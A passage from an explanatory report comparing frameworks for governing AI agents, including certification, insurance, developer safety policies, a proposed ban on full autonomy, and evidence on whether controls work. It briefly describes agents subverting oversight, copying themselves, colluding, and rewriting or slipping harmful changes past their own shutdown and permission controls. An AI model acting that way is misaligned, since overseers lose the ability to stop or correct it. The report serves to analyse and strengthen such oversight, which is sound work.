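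Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can act as a check at all, because it has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away. The later reviews answer part of this objection, since METR publicly and strongly criticised the company's reasoning. But they don't answer the point about authority. METR can report that a model has plausibly crossed a threshold, but it can't make Anthropic act on that finding.

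### Berkeley's risk-management profile

The *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (2026), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, addresses some of the same dangers through a company's ordinary risk-management paperwork. It extends NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework, whose four functions are to govern, map, measure and manage risks. The centre had already extended the framework to general-purpose models in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the new profile adds controls as agents become more autonomous, because agents can make independent decisions and generate their own goals as they work.

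The risks in the profile include agents that subvert oversight, copy themselves or collude, and false information that spreads from one agent to the next. Suppose the furniture maker wanted to deal with the subversion of oversight under NIST's four functions. It might do the following (the example is made up):

- **Govern:** name the person who can shut the invoice agent down, and a deputy.
- **Map:** list every route by which the agent could reach its own permissions, logs or off-switch.
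- **Measure:** put a tempting route in the sandbox and count how often the agent takes it.
- **Manage:** close the routes, and rehearse a shutdown with the agent in the middle of a payment.

This approach is sensible because it breaks "loss of control", which is hard to assign to anyone in an accounts department, into specific faults that someone can be responsible for fixing, such as an agent being able to edit its own spending limit. A company that already uses NIST's framework wouldn't need a separate process for this.

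Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) makes the main objection, that the profile's controls work only if the condition they are meant to address is absent. A shutdown rule, for example, gives little protection against an agent that can rewrite it. The profile builds on methods designed for a single model producing an output, though its text acknowledges the tension.

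The strength of this objection depends on whether the agent can change the controls on it. The invoice agent can't raise its own limit because it has no access to the payment system's settings. But a coding agent that maintains the company's access-control software writes the policy as part of its job. For that agent, the company would need a separate system that it can't edit, and a person to approve every change to permissions. Even then, the person has to understand the change, and a capable agent could write a harmful one that looks harmless. The objection therefore holds only for a small but growing class of agents.

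### Certification and insurance

A small shop can't run a risk-management programme for every product it buys, so it may prefer products that an outsider has already checked. AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is used to certify agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. arc42's *AIUC-1* points out that AIUC is a commercial initiative of one small company.

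Much of the public detail comes from firms that sell related services. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for AIUC-1 support, the standard has 51 requirements. The listing also states that auditors review a company's operational controls once a year and that the agent undergoes technical testing at the start and then at least once a quarter. BSI, the British standards and certification company, audits the operational controls, which cover governance, policies and processes, and AIUC conducts the technical tests. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that a company with AI governance already in place may get certified in 5 to 10 weeks.

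Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, claims that AIUC-1 is the only agent certification to require both an auditor's review of live code, settings and logs and a test with thousands of adversarial prompts. If that is accurate, AIUC-1 has an advantage over certificates based on documents alone. But passing the test doesn't rule out a successful attack. If an agent resists 3,000 prompts, for example, the success rate of similar attacks is probably below 0.1%, by the 3/n rule. At a rate of 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. New kinds of attack may also work far more often than those in the test.

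Quarterly testing is much better than a single test before release, but a vendor that changed the model the day after a test could sell the changed agent for about three months before the next one. The vendor also chooses which agent to certify, and the standard doesn't define "AI agent". Before relying on a certificate, the online shop should check that it covers the refund agent with its payment tool switched on.

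The bigger weakness is that the vendor seeking the certificate picks and pays the auditor. Audit firms compete for its business, which gives them a reason to be lenient. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and tests the agents, and no outside accreditation body oversees the scheme. Financial audits have a similar conflict of interest, but they have regulators and legal duties to contain it.

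Insurance could supply some of the missing discipline. *AIUC-1*, by Fini, a vendor of customer-support agents, describes the standard as backed by insurance, so that a certificate carries a financial guarantee. The guarantee's value depends on the policy's limits and exclusions. In principle, an insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has good reason to insist on spending caps. If a shop has a 2% chance each year of losing £100,000 to a hijacked agent, its expected annual loss is £2,000. A cap that reduces the possible loss to £10,000 cuts this to £200, and the insurer can pass on part of the saving as a lower premium. A company that only earns commission on policies has less reason to insist on a cap.

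Insurers would find it difficult to cover many businesses that rely on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance of losing £100,000 in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all the shops use the same model and a single flaw hits them all at once, the insurer can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and a £100 million bill in the other. The average cost is £1 million a year in both cases, but very few small insurers could survive a £100 million bill. Insurers would probably exclude such failures or cap what they pay, leaving the shops with little or no cover against the event most likely to hurt all of them.

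Certification and insurance therefore suit losses that are fairly common and easy to price, such as mistaken refunds. They can do little about the catastrophes that developers' safety policies address, which no insurer could afford to cover.

### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that some agents should not be built at all, rather than built and certified. Their argument starts from a five-level scale of how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model chooses between set paths, then decides how to use tools, then controls whether the program continues. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code beyond constraints that people set beforehand.

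They then consider how each level affects values such as safety, privacy, security and accuracy. Autonomy has benefits such as speed and flexibility, but they find that risks to people grow as users give up more control. They treat safety risks as the most serious because these can kill people and damage other values. They conclude that developers should not build agents with the highest level of autonomy, because agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

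Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Crews prepared for war until people compared the warning with other systems and found the error. The case supports requiring a person to check a warning before missiles are launched. It gives weaker support for a rule about all agents, because most can't do anything nearly as harmful.

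Supporters of graduated limits, such as the World Economic Forum's promotion gates, can reply that danger depends on an agent's authority as well as its autonomy, so a company can get most of the benefit by letting agents do reversible work alone and giving them more authority as evidence accumulates. A ban would give up useful work without removing badly supervised agents whose autonomy falls below the prohibited level.

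The reply is convincing for ordinary business agents, but it relies heavily on the evidence at each gate, and tests are weakest on rare, severe failures. A company could also remove one approval step after another, each time for a good reason, and end up with an agent that nobody can realistically stop. A fixed upper limit on autonomy would prevent that.

How much the two sides disagree depends on what "fully autonomous" means. A coding agent in a sandbox writes and runs new code, but within limits that other software enforces, so a ban on agents that act beyond such limits wouldn't seem to cover it. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) argues for a similar conclusion but defines a fully autonomous system as one that can develop its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight. The customer-service agent that the World Economic Forum calls fully autonomous would probably be acceptable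 under both definitions.

Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion is easiest to defend if read narrowly, as a rule that no agent should be able to remove the limits on its own actions. Most supporters of graduated limits could accept that rule, but they would still disagree with the paper about whether any amount of evidence could justify lifting the limits later. A ban would also need someone to enforce it against developers who expect a rival to go ahead.

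### How the approaches compare

Most of these approaches leave the decisive step to the company that wants to build or use the agent. Only the legal regimes let an outsider impose a penalty. A company can combine several approaches, and usually should, because an agent could pass an AIUC-1 test and run on a model with a low catastrophic risk rating, yet still be illegal to use for rejecting job applicants.

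| Approach | Who must act | What triggers action | What evidence counts | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Deployer, through a deployment owner and a risk owner | A new deployment, an incident or a request for more authority | Sandbox tests and performance in live use | Deployer pauses the agent or cuts its authority |
| Singapore (IMDA) | Mainly the deployer | A new use, a change to the system or an anomaly | Risk factors, tests and logs | Staff step in, halt the agent or switch to a fallback |
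| Six cyber agencies | Organisations that use agents, and their security teams | Any use of an agent, with stricter limits for sensitive work | Proof of tight access and reversible actions; test scores count for less | Staff contain and reverse the damage |
| NIST | Organisations that choose to follow its guidance | Voluntary adoption | Detailed controls for agents are not yet available | No penalty |
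| EU AI Act | Model developers, providers and deployers | A high-risk use, or a model that poses systemic risk | Technical documentation, logs and compliance assessments | Regulators can impose fines or restrict the product |
| Data protection and liability law | Deployer, and sometimes the supplier | Use of personal data, or harm to someone | Records of what the agent did and why | Fines, compensation or a fresh decision |
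| Developers' safety policies | Model developer | A model reaches a capability threshold | Capability tests, alignment assessments and outside reviews | Developer decides whether to add safeguards or delay release |
| Berkeley profile | Organisations that manage risks from agents | The organisation's own risk process | Documented risks, measurements and controls | Organisation revises its controls |
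| AIUC-1 and insurance | Vendor, auditor and AIUC | An application, then yearly and quarterly checks | Audits of controls and adversarial tests | Vendor risks its certificate; insurance may cover some losses |
| Ban on full autonomy | Developers | A plan to build an agent that can act beyond set constraints | The link between lost human control and risk to people | Nothing yet, because it is only a proposal |

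## Who writes these frameworks, and is there evidence that they work?

The World Economic Forum's and Singapore's frameworks are voluntary, so a company needs some reason to trust their advice. It could look at who wrote them, since people who build and run agents know the technology well but may also have products to sell. Evidence that companies following the advice have fewer accidents would be a better reason. The contributors' names are public, but evidence about results is much more limited.

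### The Forum's contributors

The 2025 white paper from the World Economic Forum thanks 70 people from outside the Forum and its partner Capgemini, and the 2026 playbook thanks 73. By employer, they divide roughly as follows:

| Employer | White paper, 2025 | Playbook, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology firms | 39 | 42 |
| Consultancies | 3 | 3 |
| Other companies | 2 | 2 |
| Governments | 1 | 0 |
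| Universities and research institutes | 15 | 14 |
| Non-profits and standards bodies | 10 | 12 |
| **Total** | **70** | **73** |

Infosys, Cognizant and EXL are hard to classify because they sell both consulting and technology. Counting them as consultancies would add four people to that category in each column. Either way, over 60% of the names come from companies. The two lists are largely the same, with 61 people on both. The only government contributor, from Ukraine's digital ministry, appears only on the first list.

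Technology firms are in the majority because both papers draw on a working group that, in the Forum's words, "convenes chief science officers and AI producers". But the papers are mainly for organisations that adopt agents, and few ordinary adopters took part. The "other companies" are two financial firms, Zurich Insurance and Old Mutual, in 2025, and a Brazilian bank and an artist's studio in 2026. Technology firms use agents too, but unlike a small shop, they have engineers who can build a sandbox. This may be one reason the playbook has 17 steps and little advice on which ones a small company can skip.

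Capgemini had a larger role than the other firms. Five of its employees head the contributor lists alongside the Forum's staff, and the head of its consulting arm co-signed both forewords. Capgemini sells AI services, so it gains if more companies adopt agents and want help governing them. The white paper's figure that 82% of organisations plan to adopt agents comes from a 2024 survey by Capgemini's own research institute, and the playbook cites Capgemini research for its claim that unclear terms and gaps between teams caused many problems in early pilots.

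The advice may still be right, and some of it goes against Capgemini's interest, such as the test that steers companies towards ordinary automation. The adoption figures deserve more suspicion because readers can't easily check them, whereas they can judge that kind of advice on its merits.

Being listed as a contributor doesn't mean endorsing the paper. Both papers carry a disclaimer that the results "do not necessarily represent the views" of the Forum or all of its members and partners. Margaret Mitchell, who was lead author on the paper arguing against fully autonomous agents, contributed to the white paper, which treats full autonomy as one end of a scale and doesn't rule it out. A buyer therefore can't treat the playbook as a commitment by Google or Microsoft.

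### Singapore's contributors

IMDA thanks organisations rather than individuals, listing 62 under "Industry" and eight under "Government agencies". It has no heading for universities or civil society, but it uses "Industry" loosely, to include Interpol, a computing society and the Gradient Institute.

This list has more ordinary deployers than the Forum's, including the banks DBS and OCBC, the drug company MSD and the energy company SP Group. The government agencies on it include Singapore's financial regulator and its competition and consumer commission, so at least one contributor has the job of protecting customers. The list has no trade union or labour ministry, even though the framework includes a warning that employees may lose their skills as agents take over simple tasks.

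Eight organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Tencent, appear on both Singapore's list and the playbook's. This overlap helps the frameworks use similar terms, but it is another reason not to treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

### The case for letting companies help

Companies know where agents fail in practice, so they can point out details that a civil servant who had never bought or run an agent could easily miss. After getting their feedback, IMDA distinguished firms that supply a platform for building agents from those that assemble the finished product. It also added advice on tracking how often reviewers override an agent.

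Voluntary guidance can also change quickly. IMDA revised its framework four months after the first version, while the EU's duties for high-risk AI won't apply until December 2027. And companies can agree on terms across borders, which governments might struggle to do. The playbook's contributors include people from the American companies Google, Meta and OpenAI and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent.

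### The people who are missing

People affected by agents' decisions have little say in how these frameworks are written. Neither of the Forum's lists includes a trade union or a consumer group. Some of the non-profits do speak for the public, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, which joined for the playbook. Others, such as the engineering body IEEE, mainly contribute technical expertise. IMDA has an open call for feedback, but the people affected, such as rejected job applicants, are unlikely to know about it.

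*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, argues that workers, civil society and governments in the Global South should help decide what data agents log, who can search it and when agents may operate. Those decisions affect people differently. If clerks have no input into a framework, its writers could easily assume that more logging helps everyone, even though managers can use the logs to rush the clerks.

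Wider participation has drawbacks. A Chinese commentary on agent governance, 虎嗅网's *从管模型到管行为* (2026), gives the example of a city that uses an agent to approve welfare payments. The government saves time, but applicants may not know that software was used to decide their case or how to challenge the decision. The commentary supports letting such people participate, but warns that the process is slow and hard to turn into technical standards.

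The second problem seems easier to solve than the commentary suggests. Without having to design the agent, welfare applicants could ask that every refusal include a reason and the name of someone who can reconsider it, and a tester could check for both.

The other main weakness is that neither framework binds anyone. At the 2026 G7 meeting, leaders of AI companies made a similar proposal to governments, offering to share some oversight duties through a common system for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting, provided that governments and civil society join the process and someone can enforce the results. Those conditions are sensible for the agent frameworks too. Until the frameworks are enforceable, a buyer can write the playbook's requirements into a contract, though this protects only the buyer and works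 only if the supplier agrees.

### Too many sets of rules

Several groups worry that guidance is multiplying faster than anyone can reconcile it. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) discusses ways to compare the different rules. Partnership on AI warns that national and international initiatives are spreading without a clear way to converge or to reach mutual recognition, where countries accept each other's checks.

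*Shaping global governance of AI agents*, a Brookings article by Signé and Yee Amezaga, argues that agents strain existing models of governance. According to a commentary by 虎嗅网, their position is that governance should now focus on what a system did, why it had permission and who is responsible. The commentary adds that an agent's tool calls can reach servers in other countries at any step, so a company may cross a border without planning to. If every country has its own standards, an international company faces high compliance costs. The commentary suggests including legal jurisdiction in the agent's authorisation.

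The Forum's authorisation profile already has a place for this in its operating context section, which lists the countries involved. But listing them doesn't resolve conflicts between their laws. If one country requires a company to keep a log and another requires it to delete the same log, the company must either break one of the laws or keep the agent out of one of the countries.

Common rules could also be weak, since the easiest standard to agree on is often the least demanding. Countries could instead share definitions and testing methods while setting their own limits. Partnership on AI's proposal for a shared collection of validated evaluations would support this. An Irish shop could then understand a test done in Singapore without accepting Singapore's limit on wrong refunds.

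### What developers disclose about their agents

A company following either framework needs safety information from its suppliers, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* shows that little of it is public. For 25 of the 30 products in the index, the researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests. They found no information about outside testing for 23, and documented outside tests for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

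Half of the 30 products refer to an AI safety framework, such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's policy. Since 25 disclose no internal safety results, at least ten refer to a framework without publishing results for the agent itself. A framework describes what a developer intends to do, so a buyer can't learn from it how the product performed in testing.

Business platforms, the products that companies are most likely to buy for office work, have the largest gaps. Information was missing for 66% of their safety entries, compared with 44% for chat products. HubSpot's agents, for example, have had an outside security test, but the public account omits the methods and results. Many business platforms instead publish general security certificates, which can show that a supplier protects its customers' data but not that its agent makes sound decisions.

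The researchers counted only public information, and some suppliers may share more with customers privately. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The index also leaves out agents built for a single field, such as law, so these proportions may not hold for specialist products.

An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), similarly found that developers published plenty about what their agents could do and much less about safety. The two editions used different criteria for choosing products, so comparing them can't establish whether disclosure is improving.

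The newer edition can't show whether the frameworks changed anything either, because it covers products up to 31 December 2025, about five weeks after the Forum's white paper came out and before Singapore's framework and the playbook did. It is most useful as a baseline. A later edition that examined the same 30 products could show whether more developers had begun to publish test results, though new laws or customer pressure might also explain any increase.

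### Who follows the advice?

The index describes suppliers, while most of the frameworks' advice is for deployers. Surveys of deployers tend to measure whether they use agents. The index cites a mid-2025 survey of 1,993 companies by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. The index warns that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. McKinsey, for example, also advises companies on AI.

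Neither this figure nor Capgemini's 82% measures governance, so neither shows how many companies follow the Forum's or IMDA's advice. A company counts as "experimenting" whether software enforces its agent's limits or nobody has set any.

A good survey of how companies govern their agents would come from an organisation that doesn't sell agents or advice about them. It would need to ask for more than a description of the company's governance, because a company can truthfully report that a person approves every payment even if that person approves them all unread. Answers would be harder to exaggerate if the survey asked when staff last practised shutting the agent down, how long it took, and how many of the agent's permissions the company has removed in the past year. Researchers could then visit a sample of the companies to check the answers.

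### What the case studies can show

The case studies in IMDA's framework are the most detailed accounts of companies putting this kind of advice into practice. They show that the advice is workable, but the companies report on their own work, and there is no comparison group.

Ant International, a payments company, is testing a method in which employees describe an agent's task in plain language and confirm the procedure before software turns it into code. The workflow then checks its own output. One check tries to reconstruct the original task from the answer, and another has separate language models review that answer. The workflow stops after a set number of failed attempts. Another company could learn a lot from this design, but the account includes no count of the mistakes the checks caught or missed. The account of the Dayos help desk, which sorts IT tickets into tiers by risk, also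 lacks this count.

IMDA's way of collecting examples also favours successes. It asks for deployments that demonstrate part of the framework and credits contributors by name, so a company whose agent paid a forged invoice despite a human approval step has little reason to submit its case. The published cases could all look good even if the same practices often failed elsewhere.

Some of the practices also came before the framework. GovTech began its limited pilot of coding assistants in October 2025, three months before IMDA published the first version, so the framework can't have caused the pilot. IMDA is open about having collected current practices from agencies and leading companies. The framework can still be useful to companies that haven't tried these methods.

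IMDA could make future case studies more informative by asking each company for the number of tasks and errors before and after it added a control. Even then, errors might have fallen because the company also switched to a better model. The company could test for this by running the new model with and without the control on the same test cases.

### Why incident counts can mislead

Reports of accidents are easy to misread, though they seem like a more direct measure. The index lists known incidents or security concerns for eight of its 30 products. Those eight include ChatGPT and Claude Code, which are two of the four products with a safety document specific to the agent. The other six are among the 26 products without one, a rate of 23% compared with 50%. But ChatGPT and Claude Code are very well known, so more people use them and more researchers look for their faults. The difference in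 rates doesn't show that publishing safety information makes an agent dangerous.

Public incident databases have the same problem, because they collect reported failures but not the number of agents that ran without one. Suppose a database contains 30 incidents at companies that follow a framework and 60 at companies that don't (these figures are made up). If the first group runs 1,000 agents and the second runs 4,000, the first group's incident rate is 3%, twice the second group's 1.5%, even though it had half as many incidents.

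Good monitoring can also make a careful company look worse. Suppose two companies each run 1,000 agents. In a year, the careful company has 10 incidents and detects 9 of them, while the other has 20 and detects 6. The careful company reports more incidents even though it had half as many. Both frameworks recommend better logging, so any company that follows that advice will probably find problems it used to miss.

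### What better evidence would look like

A fair comparison would follow similar agents with and without the recommended practices, and look equally hard for incidents in both groups. If 2% of deployments have a serious incident each year and the practices cut that to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 deployments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Few companies run that many agents, so several would have to pool their records, including those of incidents they would rather not disclose.

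Smaller studies could test individual practices. A company could test whether asking clerks to write a reason improves their decisions by randomly assigning clerks to the old or new approval form and planting forged invoices among the real ones. If the new form raised the share of forgeries caught from 80% to 90%, about 200 planted invoices in each group would usually be enough to detect the improvement, provided they were spread over many clerks.

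Other parts of the frameworks need different evidence. A tester can check in an afternoon whether a payment system enforces a spending limit, but testing whether a second signature on an authorisation profile prevents accidents is much harder. A large company could require the second signature in a random half of its departments and compare how many faulty profiles get through with and without it.

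*How can we best evaluate agentic AI* (Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues, 2026) calls for a research plan on measurement, because many existing evaluation methods suit agents poorly and governance needs evidence to keep up with the technology. Such a plan should cover the controls as well as the agents. The Forum and IMDA are well placed to help, since they already work with many of the companies that have the records. They could start by asking a few of these companies to run the same small experiment on a control and publish the result even if the control made no difference.
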